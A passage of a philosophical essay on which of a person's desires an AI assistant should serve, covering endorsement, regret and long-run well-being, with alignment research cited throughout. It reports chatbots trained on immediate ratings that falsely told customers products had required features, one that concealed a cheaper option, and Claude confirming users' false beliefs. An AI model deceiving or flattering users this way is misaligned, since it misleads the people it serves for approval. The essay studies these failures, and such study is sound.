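Part of this is factual, and a designer can approximate it by giving people information and asking again. But David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all the information the theory requires. To compare two lives properly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside, and one might be that of an Amish person who has never known any alternative. Someone with vivid memories of many other lives cannot experience that life as the Amish person does. The informed self might instead live each life in turn, forget it, and recall them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would produce a single perspective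 from which to judge them fairly.

In an objection published in 1995, Connie Rosati asked why the actual person should listen to her informed counterpart. Absorbing so much information could change someone's character, and character affects how people react to facts. Suppose the app user is shy. Her informed counterpart has lived through a thousand easy friendships and may no longer be shy. If the counterpart finds the app pointless, that may reflect her new confidence more than anything the actual user has overlooked. We could stipulate that the counterpart stays shy, but then we have chosen which of the user's traits should shape the counterpart's judgment.

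A defender can fall back on a modest version, in which the informed self knows only a few facts relevant to the decision. People often defer to such advice, and it works well for Lonnie because nobody doubts that he has reason to want to recover. But if the user and her informed counterpart agree about every effect of the evenings and differ only about whether easy conversation is worth having, extra knowledge does not explain why the counterpart's desire should prevail.

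### How reliable the reports are

All these theories concern what a person sincerely thinks, or would think. A designer has only what the person says, and psychologists have found that people can be poor at reporting why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they talked about differences in the stockings. The ratio is close to the one in the companion-app log, so the noisy-rationality formula would give a gap of almost 1.39 between two identical objects.

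Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. According to Wu, participants detected only 13% of these switches at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

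Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral questions in 2012. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a paper survey. A trick page then reversed the wording of some statements, so that the marks expressed the opposite view. Participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals, and some then defended the position they had just rejected.

Wu ran a version with the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better of two AI answers in 20 pairs. In four of these trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. Participants objected on only 9% of the 200 switched trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person, who had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, praised the accuracy of the rejected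 answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

Some participants noticed a switch without reporting it. Wu counted a detection only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed answer was not their choice. But some people wrote justifications that fitted their original answer, and nine who had reported no switches described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers were also forgettable text that participants had little reason to care about. By contrast, a man who has been trying for three years to stop opening an app would probably notice if he were told that he loved it.

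The evidence that such mistakes last is more worrying for the designer. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices of faces shifted toward the ones they had been tricked into defending, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote. If an assistant asks what someone most enjoys about their evenings on the app, the person may come up with reasons and then believe them. They would sincerely endorse those evenings, even though the question had helped produce the endorsement.

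Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place raters' responses on a spectrum from genuine preferences to answers given by people with no opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from two sets of ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Developers may miss such problems in their usual checks. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

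Even careful answers can disagree with one another if the questions differ. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, a 2012 study by the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones, asked people both questions about imaginary decisions. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed six. The two answers matched about 83% of the time. When they differed, it was more often because people said they would choose the option with more money but expected the other to make them happier. Their expectations about purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped explain what they said they would choose.

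These mismatches may be mistakes, or people may reasonably want some things more than their own happiness. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. If the app user says that he would choose the app and that phoning a friend would make him happier, he has given two considered answers, and a designer has to decide which one to act on.

### Endorsements that seem wrong

Even if reports were perfectly reliable, some would still seem to support the wrong conclusion about which desires have authority. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask who else is on the raft, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak.

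The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit for lying to protect Jim. During their time on the river, he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and this keeps him from turning Jim in, although he never concludes that Jim ought to be free. By Frankfurt's test, Huck looks like the unwilling addict, since he acts on a desire that he does not want to act on. If an interviewer had asked for his considered view, Huck would have said that his urge to protect Jim deserved no weight.

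Korsgaard could say that Huck has not reflected far enough, which is surely true. But we are confident of it because we know that slavery is wrong, so we are judging his reflection by the verdict it produced. Someone interviewing the app user has no agreed verdict to check against. The user may disown the app because he has seen clearly what it does to him, or because he grew up in a family that despised idle talk.

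Endorsement can also go wrong in the other direction. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get without the person being aware of it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

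The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for long enough may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want nothing they are unlikely to get. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, even though widows in India were an especially deprived group. Martha Nussbaum later described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or complain about their conditions until a government program taught them to compare those conditions with other people's.

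In the companion-app example, a woman with no friends nearby might say, after long thought, that the app is all the company she wants. We could test whether she has adapted to her isolation by introducing her to people she gets on with and asking again after a year. If she then prefers their company, her earlier endorsement probably depended on her isolation. But she may also have adapted to her new circumstances, so the change alone does not show which endorsement to trust.

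Nussbaum recognizes that adaptation is often healthy. Most children stop wishing they could fly like birds, and nobody thinks society has wronged them. To separate these cases from the women in Andhra Pradesh, she relies on a list of capabilities that every human life should include, such as bodily health and the ability to form attachments. The list is plausible, but it is a normative assumption, and it largely determines which contented reports to discount. Serene Khader and other critics have also warned against assuming that poor women have adapted whenever they accept bad terms, since some know what they are giving up and have made the best bargain available.

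### Systems that ask for reasons

Some researchers have begun to collect people's reasons along with their choices, or to interview them about what they value. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that one choice can have many explanations. In its example, a user writes a nonsense sentence to a chatbot, and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies. The rater wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English", but an observer who saw only the choice might guess that the rater likes detail.

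Their method produces a constitution, a list of written principles for training a language model. A language model rewrites each rater's reasons as general principles, groups similar ones, summarizes each group, and keeps the principles that best predict what raters chose. Bell and colleagues add a second set of principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. They found that the two sources emphasized different things. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons for particular choices but in 11.5% of the general statements. These came from different datasets, so the difference may not be due only to what people were asked, but someone judging two polite replies would probably have little reason to bring up discrimination.

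They then showed 51 people their new constitution and one inferred from choices alone. 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 10 preferred the other. A separate group of 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and neither set was significantly more popular. What people endorsed seems to have depended on whether they saw a whole constitution or a single principle.

In this method, reasons mainly help to interpret choices. If a rater explains that she chose an answer because it recommended phoning a friend, we know better what she wanted, but we still don't know whether her wanting it counts in its favor. Bell and colleagues don't treat their scores as public support. They say the people affected should discuss and ratify the list before anyone trains a model on it, and considered approval gets its authority from that step.

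*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives reflection authority earlier. Its process, moral graph elicitation, begins with a chatbot interview about how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or about a time when the participant lived by it, or about someone they admire. These questions are meant to identify what the person pays attention to when choosing. The process keeps only the criteria that the person regards as part of living well, not those that are merely useful for something else. The result is a short "values card", which the participant can edit.

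Other participants then read GPT-4-written stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and vote on whether that person has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define a new value as wiser, for a given person and situation, if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one there. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other concerns. If a majority votes that the person has become wiser, the two cards are linked. An algorithm originally used to rank web pages then finds the values that come out wisest. It counts a vote for one value over another as indirect support for any value that people think is wiser still.

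In a trial of this method, 500 Americans took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value had not won. The votes also formed a fairly consistent ordering, with only one small loop of values ranked above each other.

The stories are the weakest step, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the result. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that some people would also accept an equally persuasive story for the opposite change, and it would help to know how many.

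The interview would produce different results for our two app users. The first might say that when she opens the app, she looks for a chance to put a thought into words without worrying how it sounds, which could become a values card. If the second says that he opens it out of habit, he has named no criterion that he thinks is part of living well, so nothing about the app goes on a card. His desire to open the app is excluded before anyone votes because of how the researchers defined a value.

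*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests a shorter exercise. Participants spend seven minutes with a language model instructed to stay neutral, help them separate what they know from what they assume, and explore opposing views without pressure. They then discuss a policy in groups of three. A control group watches an unrelated video instead of talking with the model. Comparing the groups can show whether reflection changes a discussion, but judging that change to be an improvement requires a separate standard for good discussion.

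*Full-Stack Alignment* draws on moral graph elicitation in a broader proposal for AI systems and institutions. If a user mentions "healthy living", for example, the assistant would ask whether he cares about vitality and joy in moving around, rather than simply optimize his blood test results. It would try to distinguish fleeting wants from lasting values he would endorse on reflection.

| Proposal | What people provide | Where reflection receives authority |
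|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Reasons for their choices, and general statements about AI | People discuss and ratify the final principles |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | What they attend to in meaningful choices, and votes on changes of value | The interview discards merely useful criteria, and a majority decides which value is wiser |
| *Full-Stack Alignment* | Values in a structured form | The assistant favors what users would endorse on reflection over what they want at the moment |

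*Full-Stack Alignment* asks economists what counts as "full information", and one could ask in turn how much reflection is enough and who should prompt it. A fair reply is that the paper never claims to be neutral. It proposes to limit what can count as a value, and to treat a new value as better than an old one if it repairs an error or omission. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these proposals normative assumptions. Stating them openly lets a critic such as Arpaly object to the particular step at which Huck's interview would go wrong.

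## Regret as evidence

Before an evening on the companion app, a person can only predict how they will feel about it afterwards, but by the next morning they know. If they then wish they had phoned the friend instead, a designer has evidence she could not have got from the log or from an interview the day before. How much this evidence shows about which desire has authority depends on exactly what the person regrets.

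### What a person can regret

Suppose the user opens the app on an evening when his friend, who is about to move abroad, is hoping for a call. He has no way of knowing this. When he finds out, he regrets the result, but he would make the same choice again with the same information. On another evening he expects to be in bed by eleven and is still talking to the app at two. He regrets this as a mistake, because he would have chosen differently had he known how late he would stay up. On a third evening everything goes as he expected and nothing else in his life suffers, yet he regrets the desire for the app itself and wishes it had not moved him at all.

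Someone who thinks the desire has authority can regret a result or a mistake as bitterly as anyone. Sometimes the regret presupposes that authority. For example, if the app crashes at five past eight, the user may regret not having installed a more reliable one. Only regret at the desire itself concerns whether it was worth acting on, so only this kind bears directly on authority.

Regretting a desire is easy to confuse with regretting having acted on it. Suppose someone spends an evening on an app, misses a conversation and loses sleep, then says "I shouldn't have given in." He may mean only that the sleep and conversation mattered more. If satisfying the desire was worth 4 and what he lost was worth 6, he was wrong to open the app, but the desire still counted for something. A designer could ask him whether he would still wish he hadn't wanted the app if he had lost nothing by using it.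 If he regrets only the losses, he will say no.

Even a clear yes is another reflective report, given after the event instead of before it. Watson's question about second-order desires applies here too, because we still need a reason to side with the man in the morning against the same man at eight o'clock. He can now report more accurately when he went to bed, but hindsight doesn't obviously make him a better judge of what is worth wanting.

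The word "regret" can also mean either a judgment or a preference. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses it for an all-things-considered preference not to have done what one did. People can lack that preference and still judge that they chose wrongly, as some of the cases below show.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Regret at a mistake is the easiest kind to study, because an experimenter can control what people believe. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation about buying a television has to guess whether the television will be any good, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising hopes that the product won't meet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to collect the ratings after the customer learns what the product is like.

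They write a person's utility after the conversation as a discounted sum of rewards,

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the person's preferences and the sum runs over the steps after the conversation. An immediate rating reflects the utility that the person expects, given beliefs that the chatbot may have distorted. For a hindsight rating, a separate world model simulates what happens next without seeing what the chatbot told the customer, and the evaluator rates the service knowing that outcome. The simulation has to stop somewhere. If it covers N steps, the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

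γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each, a customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, asked a chatbot about three options. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer could not see the features. A language model played the customer, judged which of two chatbots gave better service, and simulated the outcomes. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons and used most of them to train smaller language models.

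They also gave each purchase a score they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A purchase that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

In the shopping setting, training on immediate ratings pushed simulated satisfaction up and true utility down. One model finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that televisions had features they lacked. When evaluators learned whether the purchase met the requirement, the same training produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Liang and colleagues saw the same divergence for restaurants and courses, and hindsight again improved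 utility. It still helped, though a little less, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

Because simulated customers might not behave like real ones, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of 10 scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated evaluator every time. They then ran a shopping study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant received a requirement for the item, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

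| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal mistakes, at least in a five-minute exercise with imaginary purchases.

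But the researchers assigned the requirement that defines "true utility." They did not ask whether 8K resolution was worth wanting, or whether the buyer needed a television. The returns show regret at a mistake that more honest information would have prevented. The study assumes that the desire should be satisfied and examines how to do so without deception. The formula makes the same assumption, since θ stays fixed while the person's beliefs change.

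In the companion-app example, hindsight ratings could correct for a user's repeated underestimates of how late he will stay up. If he learns how late he stayed up and still rates the evenings highly, training on his ratings will teach the assistant to recommend the app. Someone who denies that the desire has authority will think the training has faithfully reproduced the wrong standard.

### Regret in real conversations

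In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret outside the laboratory, in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when people have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. They chose these conditions because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

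The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models review the conversations. One model discarded those with little relevance, and a second rated the rest for the chatbot's potential to disempower the user, for example by confirming delusions, passing judgment on the user's partner or writing complete scripts for personal messages. On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems.

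Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have actually made judgments that were not their own or acted against their values. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more approval than average.

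The researchers often identified an action as contrary to someone's values because the user expressed regret, so this result may not be a natural version of the shopping study, in which people approve at first and regret it later. People who tell a chatbot they regret its advice can be expected to give it a thumbs down too. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so a user who regretted a message a week later and never mentioned it would not appear in the figures. They regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound for this reason.

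In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many then said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These remarks could express any of the three regrets. A user might be upset because the recipient blocked him, because he had believed a confident prediction about how she would reply, or because he now thinks he should never have wanted to win her back. The users' exact words might help distinguish these, but the published summaries contain illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations. To study regret at a desire, researchers would have to interview the users.

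Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. They suggest that developers should train such models on long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. That would detect more regret, but developers would still need to decide which regrets show that a desire should have been resisted.

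### Expecting to be glad

People often decide what to do now based partly on how they expect to feel later. Harman describes an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning.

She then considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of conceiving a child. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier when she is older and that a baby now would disrupt her education. She also knows that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. If "I'll be glad I did it" is a good enough reason to stay in and write, it seems to be a good enough reason for the girl to have the baby, yet almost everyone thinks she should wait.

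Harman traces the problem to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, according to which people should prefer something now if they reasonably expect to prefer it later, the later preference will be reasonable, and they won't be in a worse position to judge then. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about belief. Beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same, so it makes sense to defer to a future self who has at least as much evidence. But what we can reasonably prefer can change without our learning anything, because who we love changes. The mother can reasonably prefer a world with her child in it because she loves that child. The girl doesn't yet have a child to love, so she can't justify the preference in this way.

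Harman argues that the mother's preference need not be unreasonable, since love need not have clouded her judgment. She may see clearly that things would have gone better if she had waited, and she can admit this without wishing her child away.

Another critic might point out that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy wouldn't exist. The same reasoning supports both choices. Harman agrees that this is a sign of a fault in the reasoning but doubts that it fully explains the fault. When people expect to be glad either way, they usually conclude that both options are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not. The girl also can't just choose what she would be more glad of. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family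 worse off. She would be intensely glad if she had the child, but only mildly satisfied with her prudence if she didn't.

Harman's other main example is more controversial. Parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby can expect to love the deaf adult their child becomes and to be glad of their choice. She thinks this gladness would be reasonable, but that they should choose the implant, because deafness limits a life more than deaf culture adds to it. Many deaf advocates reject that comparison. Both sides can agree that the parents are glad and that their gladness is reasonable, so it cannot settle the dispute.

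She accepts that the reasoning can be good. Working on the paper really was better than seeing the film, and this was why she would be glad. Later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is right, but not when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that she had refuted the principle only for cases involving love. Harman answers that once we know the principle is false in general, we have no reason to accept a restricted version. This seems too quick, since her own explanation relies on love and changes in character, and an evening of writing involves neither. But even if her refutation covers only cases involving love, it might still cover the companion app. Sharma and colleagues describe users who gave a chatbot a name, an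 anniversary date and a shared history, and who said they loved it. Someone this attached will probably be glad of every evening that led to the attachment. Whether that gladness is reasonable depends on whether the attachment is reasonable, and people who disagree about the desire for the app will also disagree about the attachment.

Regret might go wrong in the opposite way. Harman asks whether an aversion could make it reasonable to wish one had not done something, even though it was right and turned out for the best. She considers being tortured to save one's child, but doubts that a parent could reasonably regret it, and leaves the question open. In a less dramatic case, the app user might make close friends at forty and come to resent every evening in his thirties that he didn't spend with them. His resentment would be understandable, but it would be poor evidence that his desire for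 the app counted for nothing before he met them.

### Experiences that change what one values

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that we can't predict how we will feel after some choices. An experience may be impossible to imagine without having had it, and it may also change what the person cares about most. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted say that life is wonderful, that a human can't understand what it is like, and that they would never go back. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but it reflects vampires' preferences, and someone who still loves sunlight may question whether it is relevant to their own choice.

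Paul thinks becoming a parent is a real choice of this kind. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person assigns a value to each outcome by imagining what it would be like, and weights each value by the outcome's probability. Someone who cannot imagine parenthood can't do this. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, including the new preferences it would bring.

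Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, holds that it is possible to imagine parenthood beforehand, and that even if it weren't, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also discusses an objection that her earlier argument raises. Parents may recommend parenthood too confidently because they are glad their children exist and don't realize that they could reasonably be glad whether or not having children was the better choice.

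Another reply is that people can treat their future preferences as one more thing they are uncertain about. Richard Pettigrew develops this idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person could use evidence about how parenthood changes people to estimate how much each of their possible future selves would value it. They would still need to decide how much weight to give the preferences of their past, present and future selves, and the evidence might not determine those weights.

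Parfit thought that theories which base reasons on desires can't explain how reasons we will have later can bind us now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts only part of this criticism but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. If so, tomorrow's regret might sometimes be a reason to close the app tonight. But expecting to feel regret doesn't establish that it is the kind that gives a reason.

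Three years of ordinary evenings on a companion app might be transformative, even though a single evening is not. Suppose a shy woman learns from the app to enjoy conversations in which nobody interrupts or disagrees with her, and eventually finds her old friends tiring. She says she has no regrets, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Both selves have accurate beliefs about her evenings, so an assistant that consults only the later one is assuming that the later self's values are the ones that matter.

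### Affirming a choice that was wrong

R. Jay Wallace discusses the young mother's attitude to her past in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that loving someone involves being glad, all things considered, that they exist. The mother's child would not exist if she had waited, so her love also commits her to affirming her decision to conceive at fourteen. She therefore can't regret that decision on balance. Even so, Wallace thinks the decision was unjustified when she made it and remains unjustified.

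Many people value careers and ways of life that depend on unjust social arrangements. Wallace argues that if they affirm their own lives without reservation, they may be committed to affirming the injustices that made those lives possible, even though their attachment does not make the injustices acceptable.

A natural reply is that affirmation doesn't have to spread in this way. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to be alive and still wish the war had never happened. She knows she would not exist without the war, and may have no settled preference about the two taken together. Wallace could answer that someone who is glad to be alive only when she avoids thinking about the war has not fully affirmed her life. This may be right about full affirmation, but it isn't clear that love or contentment requires that much.

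The dispute is about how often people can regret a choice without wishing away something they love. Neither side thinks that the absence of regret makes a choice right. If the companion-app user later marries someone he met in an online forum for people who use the app, he may be unable to wish that he had never opened the app. His lack of regret would largely reflect how he feels about his marriage, so it would be very little evidence about whether his earlier desire deserved to be satisfied.

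### When nobody regrets the choice

Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows how a person can make a poor choice and have nothing to regret. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and would have found that its racks adjusted as promised. In training, evaluators had learned only about the item the customer bought, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down for hiding a cheaper one. The researchers could fix this by revealing all three dishwashers on offer, but nobody can show the app user the friendships he would have had if he had spent three years of evenings on the phone.

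People may also talk themselves into being satisfied. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are noisy, and the choice is further evidence of what the woman liked all along, so her second rating will tend to agree with it. Later experiments that allow for this problem still find some rationalization. For any one person, though, it is hard to tell whether she rates her choice highly because she has justified it to herself or because she chose well.

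Satisfaction with a choice also depends on whether people can reverse it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported in 2002 that photography students who could not exchange the print they had chosen to keep liked it more than those who could. By the same mechanism, an app user whose friends have drifted away for good might regret it less than one who could still call them. This resembles Elster's adaptive preferences, except that the person's own choices helped remove the alternatives.

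In other cases, whatever made the choice bad also keeps the person from regretting it. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of users who had acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Most of them went on believing these things. Some had lost money or damaged their relationships. A designer can say that these users were mistaken, because there are facts about whether the police were following them. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and keeps them happy with those choices. A critic who denies that the desire for the companion app has authority may suspect that the app works like a mild version of this drug. To make that case about users who have no false beliefs, the critic would first have to explain what is wrong with their choices.

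## Long-run well-being as evidence

A choice that a person never regrets may still leave them worse off. Someone could grow lonelier over a year of evenings on a companion app without connecting the two, so neither regret nor an interview would reveal the harm. Researchers could look for it by giving some people the app at random and measuring everyone's well-being. If the app users did worse, a designer would have a good reason to stop recommending it. To conclude that their desire for it had no authority, she would also need to decide what to measure and assume something about how authority depends on well-being.

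### What the measures record

Momentary affect is how good or bad someone feels when asked. Researchers collect it by prompting people during the day, or just before and after an activity. Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. People report symptoms of depression and anxiety over the past few weeks on clinical questionnaires. On social scales, they report how lonely they feel or how many friends and relatives they could turn to for help.

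These measures can give different results for the same person. An app user might enjoy every evening and call himself fairly satisfied, but have nobody to ring in an emergency.

Self-reports of happiness are also noisy. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) reports that people are more likely to say they are unhappy if the survey has just asked about dating, and that passing moods strongly affect the answers. But reported happiness correlates with how often people smile, how happy they seem to others, and physical signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. A single answer is weak evidence about one person, but averages over thousands of answers can reveal fairly small differences between groups.

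### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. He measured liking in rats by their facial reactions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats no longer ate by themselves and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. In a later experiment, mice bred to have unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly toward a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no more signs of enjoying it than those mice.

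Robinson and Berridge had already used this distinction in 1993 to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively, which fits the theory.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a pull triggered by cues, such as the sight of a syringe, rather than a considered desire. A choice log does not distinguish between the two. The 1.39 gap in favor of the app might reflect how much the user enjoys it, or a pull that starts when his phone buzzes at eight o'clock.

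If the user's desire to use the app turned out to be mostly a pull, Heathwood would say that satisfying it does him little good, since nothing about the app attracts him. But this is Heathwood's premise, not something Berridge found. People also want things they don't expect to enjoy, such as finishing a marathon, and many would disagree that the lack of pleasure makes the desire worthless.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

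*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether wanting and liking diverge in people who talk to AI. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to change its behavior. This one made the chatbot more or less inclined to build a relationship, and a multiplier set its strength. At +1 the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and told the user more about itself over time. At −1 it was cold and formal. In tests, users' requests that it change its manner had little effect.

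The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the UK for the main trial, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which of five strengths each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

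After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. After the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more. Their helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. Companies usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will keep enjoying a warm manner.

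Attachment moved in the other direction. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher among people with warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, but faster with the warm versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile they felt less and less understood. By the end, people who had used warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single warm conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

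Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 language models on the same behavior and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.3.

The researchers measured health with questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, and combined the answers into an emotional score and a social score. After four weeks, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank.

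People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who had discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that discussing policy had helped, and that discussing personal matters had neither helped nor hurt. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is less reliable.

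Over the month, about 45% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to like the chatbot more and want it more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers regard this second pattern as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that it develops in one extra person for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about personal matters.

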